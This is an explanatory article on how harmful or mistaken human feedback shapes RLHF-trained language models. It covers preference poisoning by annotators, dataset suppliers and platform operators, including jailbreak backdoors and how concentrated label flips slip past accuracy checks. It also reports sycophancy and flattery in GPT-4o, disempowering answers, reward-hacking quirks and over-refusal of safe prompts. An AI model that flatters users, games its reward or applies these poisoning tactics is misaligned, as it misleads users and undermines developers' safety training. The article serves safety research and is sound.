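# Unsafe human feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

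## How human preferences train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, or approve or disapprove of them one at a time, and training then makes the kinds of answer they favoured more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of post-training, the training that follows a model's first long phase of learning to predict text. Developers also use RLHF to make models refuse dangerous requests, but if the people who give the feedback favour harmful answers, it trains the model to give them.

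Suppose someone asks a model to help plan a bank robbery, an example of a harmful goal from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). The model produces two answers. Answer A declines and offers to talk about the money trouble behind the request, while answer B sets out a plan. A person picks one, and the request, both answers and a label on the chosen answer go into the training data as a record called a preference pair. The same training code makes the model more likely to refuse such requests if the label is on A, and more likely to write robbery plans if it is on B. The record doesn't show why the person chose that answer, whether they read both, or whether they pressed the button they meant to.

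Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and, at each turn, to pick the *more harmful* of two answers. For training, the researchers then had to label the picked answer as the worse one. If they had labelled it as the better one, some 42,000 comparisons in the first batch alone would have rewarded harm. The workers could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

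### From written examples to a reward model

The standard recipe starts with a model that can only continue text. Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with unrelated fragments of web text. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate, word by word, good answers that people have written to sample prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

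The fine-tuned model then answers each prompt in a new set several times. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and samples from them, so its answers to the same prompt can differ. The literature therefore treats the model as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt and calls it the policy.

People then judge the model's answers. Bai and colleagues showed their workers two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to rank between four and nine answers, then split each ranking into pairs; a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their skill at spotting potentially harmful text, yet two of these labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues, who did not filter workers on the quality of their labels, found about 63% agreement between their workers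 and Anthropic's own researchers. Outside such projects, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback consists of users' thumbs up or down on single answers.

The final stage of training needs a score for far more answers than people could ever read. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. To get from pairs to numbers they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

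$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers to it, and $r$ is the score, or reward, of an answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

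$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the recorded winner and $y_l$ the recorded loser. Each pair pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. A label flip, meaning a pair whose recorded winner and loser have changed places, pushes the other way by the same rule.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. A reward model fitted this way therefore contains no absolute measure of harm. The relevant quantity for safety is the reward gap, which is the reward of an unsafe answer minus that of a safe answer to the same prompt. A positive gap means that the reward favours the unsafe answer.

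Zhao also warns against taking the formula as an account of human values. Real labels reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, expertise and sincere disagreement, and a single number per answer cannot distinguish these influences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure for training InstructGPT fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

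### The objective

With a reward model in place, the policy trains to produce answers that score well. Unlimited pursuit of the score would soon lead it to strange text that exploits errors in the reward model, so the usual objective includes a cost for change:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

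The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Prompts come from a collection $D$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the first term is the reward the policy earns on average from its own answers. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy:

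$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, that answer contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, to the average each time the policy gives it. The weight $\beta$ converts this into units of reward, and a larger $\beta$ pulls the policy more strongly back towards the reference model.

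*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy to the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason concerns safety, and the penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, whether towards refusals or away from them. It therefore protects good behaviour only if the reference model already behaves well. Developers also differ in how much they rely on the penalty. Bai and colleagues gave it a very low weight and suspected that they could have omitted it.

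### Four ways of using the feedback

The OpenAI and Anthropic teams both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns from answers the current policy has just sampled, called rollouts. The reward model scores each rollout, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. Another network, the value model or critic, estimates what score to expect, and the advantage is the actual result minus this estimate. An update then raises the probability of choices with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, while a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. Annotators don't see the rollouts, so their labels affect this stage only through the reward model, which scores rollouts using whatever it learned from the labelled pairs, good or bad.

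Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory, also learns on-policy but has no critic. The saving is large because, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the critic is often as big as the policy itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

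$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Take the bank robbery again, with four sampled answers, three refusals and one plan, and suppose that bad feedback has made the plan worth 1 and each refusal 0. The plan's advantage is about 1.7 and each refusal's about −0.6, so the update favours the plan. If all four answers refuse and score the same, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes the equivalent case in mathematics, where all or none of the sampled solutions are correct: nothing moves the model except the KL term. On-policy training can reward a harmful answer only after the policy has produced one.

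Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no such requirement. It is an offline method: it learns from a fixed dataset of preference pairs, without sampling and without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and turned it round, so that the policy's own probabilities express the reward. An answer's implied reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on the policy itself:

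$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the recorded winner and lowers that of the recorded loser, with more weight on pairs where the policy's current ranking disagrees with the label. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so all pairs carry the same weight, including flipped ones. If correctly labelled pairs then make refusals more likely, the policy's ranking of a flipped pair increasingly disagrees with its label, and the pair's weight grows. The harmful answer is also already in the dataset, even if the policy would never have written it.

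Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from individual answers marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Write $\rho$ for $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and $z_0$ for the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is $\lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))]$ on an approved answer and $\lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))]$ on a disapproved one, where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of feedback. Training therefore pushes $\rho$ above $z_0$ for approved answers and below it for disapproved ones. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It also largely ignores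 examples whose $\rho$ is extreme, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may reduce the effect of some mislabelled data, at the risk of missing hard examples that matter. For harmful requests, the main consequence is that a single thumbs up on a robbery plan is a complete training example, with no refusal for comparison.

### Safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It can use written examples of refusals, but it usually uses the process described above, with labels that favour the safe answer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training shifts probability towards safer answers. The paper also describes a variant in which another AI model supplies some or all of the judgements, following a written set of rules.

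Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two goals conflict. A reward model fitted mainly to one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Labels from people who sincerely wanted helpful answers were therefore enough to produce a reward model that tended to score the more harmful answer higher. Reward models fitted to a mixture of both datasets did well on both qualities. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses separate preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reports better results than from a single combined preference. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

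Whether RLHF makes a model safer depends on what human labellers prefer. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), RLHF counts as a safety procedure only if the preferences people express allow training to remove the unsafe capabilities the model started with.

### Unsafe feedback and who can introduce it

Unsafe feedback ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. When answers are labelled one at a time, it is a thumbs up for a harmful answer or a thumbs down for a safe refusal. The definition doesn't include motive because the training data don't record it. Some unsafe feedback is malicious, and some is a mistake. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists difficult judgements, too few experts, and systematic differences between annotators as ordinary causes of unreliable labels. Some unsafe feedback is an honest preference from a user who wanted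 the harmful answer. Preference poisoning is a narrower term for deliberately corrupting preference data to change what a model learns.

Paid annotators have the most direct access. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, analyse an annotator who writes prompts, sees two answers from the model and deliberately marks the harmful one as better. The annotator cannot write the answers, and once reinforcement learning begins, the reward model scores the rollouts. But one annotator's share of the data need not be tiny, since in Bai and colleagues' project roughly 20 prolific workers produced about 80% of the comparisons, an average of some 4% each.

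End users give feedback on answers to their own requests, without a contract, a screening test or written instructions. Dataset suppliers are another source of preferences. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) observes that developers commonly train on public preference datasets to save money, and studies an attacker who adds pairs to one. Such an attacker can write the whole pair, including the harmful answer, which an annotator who ranks a model's own outputs cannot do. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) studies the operator of a training platform, who runs RLHF for a customer. An operator could change the labels or the reward even if the customer supplied clean data.

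All of these people interfere with a process that someone else intends to be safe. In a developer's pipeline, unsafe feedback competes with honest labels on similar prompts, and its effect has to survive the fitting of the reward model, the KL penalty, any filtering, and the tests before release. Someone who controls the whole training run faces none of these obstacles. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the prompts, write a reward that favors harm, set $\beta$ as low as they like, and skip the tests, without needing to corrupt anyone else's data. An experiment in which the researchers set the reward themselves therefore measures how far training can change a model, not how easily an annotator or a user could cause the same change from inside a developer's pipeline. A dishonest platform operator is an intermediate case, because they control the run but their customer may test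 the finished model.

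## Where feedback that favours harmful answers comes from

Feedback can favour harmful answers even when nobody has deliberately poisoned it. Programmers make mistakes, and annotators hurry or receive conflicting instructions. Users also sometimes like answers that are bad for them, and developers turn those users' clicks into rewards.

### Reversed labels and rewards

Bai and colleagues had workers red-team their model, which means trying to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Workers picked the more harmful answer at each step, and the conversation continued from there. This let them lead the model further astray, so the researchers could see how far it would go. An earlier version of the task had asked workers to provoke harm but then pick the less harmful answer. Some found this confusing, which often led to errors in the data. The final protocol avoided this confusion by leaving the researchers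 to reverse the labels. They evidently did so correctly, because their reward models scored harmful replies in an outside dataset lower than harmless ones.

The protocol also made conversations get steadily worse, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to someone who persists with a harmful request. Bai and colleagues write that their models learned what not to do but little about what to do instead. Some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team advised others to have workers pick the better answer.

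*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a change to the code at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a reward. OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. They had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to pick it, however cheerful it was.

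A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, since the model would also have lost its reason to stay close to ordinary language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well, and the text stayed fluent. This description fits a double reversal. Reversing the whole of the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, and then reversing the penalty again would give, for each answer,

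$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Ziegler and colleagues give the ideal policy for the intended version as proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Reversing the sign of the reward makes it proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$. The first factor still gives more weight to natural text, but the second now gives the most weight to text the reward model scores lowest.

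Sexually explicit writing was the lowest-scoring natural text because the labellers had followed instructions to mark it down. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post about the work, they suggested giving labellers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line.

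No label in the dataset had to be wrong for this to happen. Because of the rule about explicit text, the reward model learned to score such text lowest, and the bug turned the lowest scores into the highest. Without the rule, the reversed model would probably have written gloomy prose instead. A failure this complete is easy to notice once somebody looks at the output, but a reversal that affected only a small part of a dataset would not be.

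### Hurried annotators and conflicting goals

The same OpenAI project also had a problem with labels that were processed correctly. The researchers asked for accurate summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. They concluded that labellers wanted to work fast and could quickly check whether a summary copied its source. Labellers also often disagreed with each other on the simpler task of picking the happiest of four continuations. Two labellers made the same choice only 38% of the time, compared with 62% for two of the researchers and 25% for random guessing.

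Annotators who check only what is easy to check will tend to reward answers that look good. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers with broken web links. When the team tested a reward model on a separate set of comparisons, in its three most confident mistakes it preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly favoured a detailed and subtly wrong account of how Americans elect their president. Researchers had written that answer by hand, so it may have differed from anything in the training data.

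The most detailed check of safety labels is *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the public dataset from Bai and colleagues' work. The researchers counted more than 200 models trained on that dataset. They read 400 conversations to draw up a set of categories, then used them to label a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations recorded as the harmless choice. They did not dispute the workers' ideas of what counts as harm and looked only at how the model had responded to the workers' provocation.

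The model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful in just 11.8% of the sampled conversations. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing strings of symbols. The remaining 43.7% contained explicit answers to harmful requests or hateful opinions, and were preferred because the alternative was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues did the labelling themselves, with one label per conversation, so another team might categorise some conversations differently, but the labels would have to change a great deal for refusals and explanations of harm to become a majority.

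When an annotator prefers a harmful answer to a worse one, the feedback is not unsafe in the strict sense, because no safe answer was rejected. Its effect depends on how developers use it. A reward model trained on that pair learns to score one harmful answer above the other, but learns nothing directly about how either compares with a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers is more dangerous because it trains the model to imitate the harmful text.

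Chehbouni and colleagues used both kinds of training, fine-tuning three small models on the preferred answers and then applying DPO. They chose older models that had not had extensive safety training. Versions trained only on the helpfulness data refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe requests in a standard test, while versions trained on the full dataset refused between 44% and 63%, so the flawed labels still made the models more likely to refuse. Some of these refusals may reflect incompetence rather than safety, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and one model had begun to put "sorry" in a fifth of its answers, including ones where it said it didn't understand the question. Training on the full dataset also raised refusals of *safe* requests from almost nothing to between 16% and 34%.

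Careful annotators can also produce contradictory labels if they have different instructions. In the bank robbery example, answer A declines and answer B sets out a plan. A worker on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness task might well pick B because it does what the user asked, and a red-teaming worker would pick B because it is more harmful. The researchers then reverse the red-teaming label, so B is recorded as the better answer in the first case and the worse one in the second. A reward model trained on both records can give each answer only one score, so which answer scores higher depends partly on how many labels of each kind are in the data.

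Such direct conflicts are probably rare in this dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted its conversations by topic and found almost no overlap between the two parts. The helpfulness conversations covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while the red-teaming ones tended to involve crime and slurs. A reward model can therefore largely use the topic to determine which goal applies. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on both goals at once and depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data.

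A model that judges prompts by their subject can also refuse safe ones. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming part of the dataset than in the helpfulness part, and the GPT-2 model that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the full dataset had apparently learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of danger. In a test of safe prompts that mentioned different groups of people, it refused 92% of those with the term "African American" and only 20% of those with "older".

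### Users who approve of harmful answers

Outside an annotation project, nobody assigns users a helpfulness or harmlessness task, so they judge answers by whatever they wanted at the time, which is sometimes something harmful.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in what users typed after a model's reply, such as praise, a correction or a rephrased request. They used two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people try out and compare models, and WildChat, from a free chat service whose users agreed to share their logs. From each collection they took 1,000 user messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random. They scored these messages with Perspective, an automatic tool that estimates how toxic a text is.

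Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise the model when it did not refuse an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, known as jailbreaking, and the praise served to encourage the model to continue.

The difference was small, and the scores were for the users' messages. A toxic message can get a safe answer, so the scores don't measure how many of the praised answers were harmful. Liu and colleagues also had another language model sort the feedback into groups, and it made many errors. When they tested it on conversations they had labelled in full, it distinguished praise, negative feedback and no feedback correctly only 55% of the time. Random sorting errors would make a real difference between the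 groups look smaller, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

Liu and colleagues checked whether users punish refusals, as would be expected if they reward compliance with bad requests. In 1,000 conversation turns from each of the six groups, they found no meaningful difference in refusal rates. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, whatever feedback followed. Most complaints were about poor answers. With only about 25 refusals per group in LMSYS and fewer than 10 in WildChat, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, refusals were too rare to be a major cause of negative feedback in these logs.

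The researchers also trained two small models to favour the answers that users had praised and avoid the ones they had criticised. Only one of the models improved on the two tests of general ability, which did not measure safety. Other researchers have studied safety with simulated users.

A much larger study of explicit ratings suggests something similar about a less obvious kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, where the assistant might lead someone into false beliefs, make moral judgements on their behalf, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Examples include confirming a user's elaborate theory of persecution and writing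 someone's romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how long to wait before sending them.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When there were signs that users had actually acted on the assistant's words or judgements against their own values, approval fell well below average, and many of these users expressed regret. When there were signs that users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it. Their thumbs up is sincere, and they are in a poor position to correct it.

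The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations, the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model also favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering winners, so the reward model neither favoured these answers, as users apparently did, nor selected against them. Because the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, the test can't show how often it would matter in practice.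 The result does suggest that a developer's pipeline can weaken the effect of users' preferences without removing it.

### When product signals become rewards

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings directly to the reward for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

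OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

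Changing the weights on reward signals can change which answer training favours, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs reward puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer leads by $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.1$. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2, so training favours the flattering answer.

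OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of signal that had just helped to train it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

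OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It later promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials look good. It is unclear how much of the trouble came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and each of the changes had looked beneficial when tested alone.

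In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The training data labelled answers with a heart 1 and all others 0, so a 0 usually meant that the user hadn't reacted, not that they disapproved.

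Counting hearts works against refusals. Users rarely send a heart after a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores without anyone having to give a thumbs down. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a simple safety classifier, which helped only marginally. They left the data largely unchanged, including some adversarial feedback of the kind troll detection is meant to catch, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

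They then trained three versions of a chat model, varying only the weight on the love reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
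| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues found that love and safety tended to conflict, but safety violations rose by only about 1.4 percentage points, and tripling the weight on love did not increase that rise. The separate safety reward may have limited the damage, but the researchers did not test a version without it. Helpfulness suffered more than safety. Hearts often come at the end of a friendly conversation, so the most heavily optimised model began saying goodbye, sometimes in every message, while the user was still continuing the conversation.

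Han and colleagues also proposed using the love reward model to help decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score predicted changes in real love reactions with a correlation of 0.95. They warned that it mainly measures a positive tone and should be used alongside other checks. OpenAI's experience supports the warning, since a model trained to earn users' approval will do well on a test of that approval.

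More recent work at Meta gives such signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user carried on talking within ten minutes. They kept only the thumbs up and the continued conversation, and used them to select examples for fine-tuning. The main reward came from trained annotators, because user signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering and the team could control the quality of annotations. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use user signals well in reinforcement learning.

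Annotators are not a neutral substitute, however. The project's stated aim was to increase engagement, and Nie and colleagues had annotators rank competing answers by how engaging they were. They also consistently asked annotators whether an answer was a false refusal, one of the model's most common faults. The team filtered the conversations for safety before annotation and tested safety separately. But the preference data recorded which answer would keep a user talking, and a harmful answer can do that too.

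## How biased preferences become a reward for harm

The reward gap depends on how the labels divide between safe and unsafe answers. Suppose many people compare the same two answers to a request, one safe and one unsafe, and a share $q$ of them pick the unsafe one. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap between them. The average Bradley–Terry loss over these labels is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

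The slope of this loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, which gives

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of $q$. It is zero when the labels split evenly and positive when most of them favour the unsafe answer. Its magnitude grows without limit as the labels approach unanimity.

In practice, people rarely label the same pair many times. A reward model learns from many different pairs and generalizes to similar ones, so $q$ is effectively the share of unsafe labels among pairs the model treats as similar. The same number of unsafe labels can therefore have very different effects, depending on which pairs have them.

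### Random flips

Suppose 90% of honest labels favour the safe answer, and 30% of all labels then flip at random. Of every 100 labels, 27 of the 90 safe ones become unsafe and 3 of the 10 unsafe ones become safe, leaving 66 for the safe answer. Its lead in reward shrinks from $\text{logit}(0.9) \approx 2.20$ to $\text{logit}(0.66) \approx 0.66$, but the reward model still ranks it first. In general, flipping a share $f$ of the labels at random multiplies the majority's distance from 50% by $1 - 2f$, so the majority keeps its lead until half the labels have flipped.

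Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on Bai and colleagues' public dataset. Wu randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the training labels, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the preferred answer's average lead in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion reached that point at about 33%. The formula above gives a halving point of just under 19% for a 90% majority, so the results are roughly the size one would expect. At 50% flips, confident correct predictions had fallen from 39% of test pairs to almost none, but confident mistakes had not become more common, so the models had lost the preference without learning the opposite one.

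Other evidence supports this, and noise seems to affect safety labels particularly little. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that 25% random label noise lowered a reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.843 to 0.804. Scores on the test's safety section stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 in every condition except the one with entirely random labels. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal than those in harder categories such as reasoning.

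A flip rate of 30% is plausible. Wu infers that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong before any deliberate flips, based on the disagreement between Bai and colleagues' workers and researchers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noisy share of the same dataset at 39%. Even at that rate, correct labels would still be the majority if the errors were spread evenly.

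Random errors are therefore a poor explanation for a reward model that favours harm, though they make one easier to produce. In the example, somebody would have to change 41 safe labels in every 100 to reverse the original 90% majority, but only 17 after the random flips.

### Flips concentrated on one topic

Real labeling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a preference label is flipped as depending on the content and on how the two answers compare. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Deliberate flips can be even more concentrated.

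Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 500 of which concern one hazardous topic, and all 500 labels favour the safe answer. Flipping 400 of those labels corrupts only 0.4% of the dataset, but 80% of the labels on that topic now favour the unsafe answer, and the fitted reward model scores that answer higher by $\text{logit}(0.8) \approx 1.39$. The other 99,500 pairs do not reduce this gap if the reward model can distinguish this topic from the others.

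Now suppose that the reward model cannot distinguish these 500 pairs and treats them as part of a broader group of 10,000 dangerous requests, all otherwise labelled correctly. The 400 flips are then 4% of the group, and the safe answer keeps a lead of about 3.2. A reward model that recognises finer distinctions can learn more precise safety rules, but a few bad labels can also teach it a precise exception. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that changing a small, safety-relevant share of the labels sharply lowered a reward model's safety score but barely changed its chat score.

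Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as a mean over a set of prompts, so a rare topic has little influence on it. The hazardous topic in the example makes up 0.5% of the data. On a correctly labelled test set with the same mix of topics, accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, even though the reward model would rank every pair on that topic wrongly. Half a point is about the standard error of an accuracy measured on a test set the size of Wu's. If the test pairs came from the same corrupted data, four in five of the labels on the topic would agree with the reward model, and accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 points.

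A separate test on the topic would expose the problem at once, but the developers would have to think of the topic first. Another reason general benchmarks may miss the problem is that their prompts differ from those used in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a policy, and found that accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark was much less useful for identifying the best reward model than accuracy on the training prompts.

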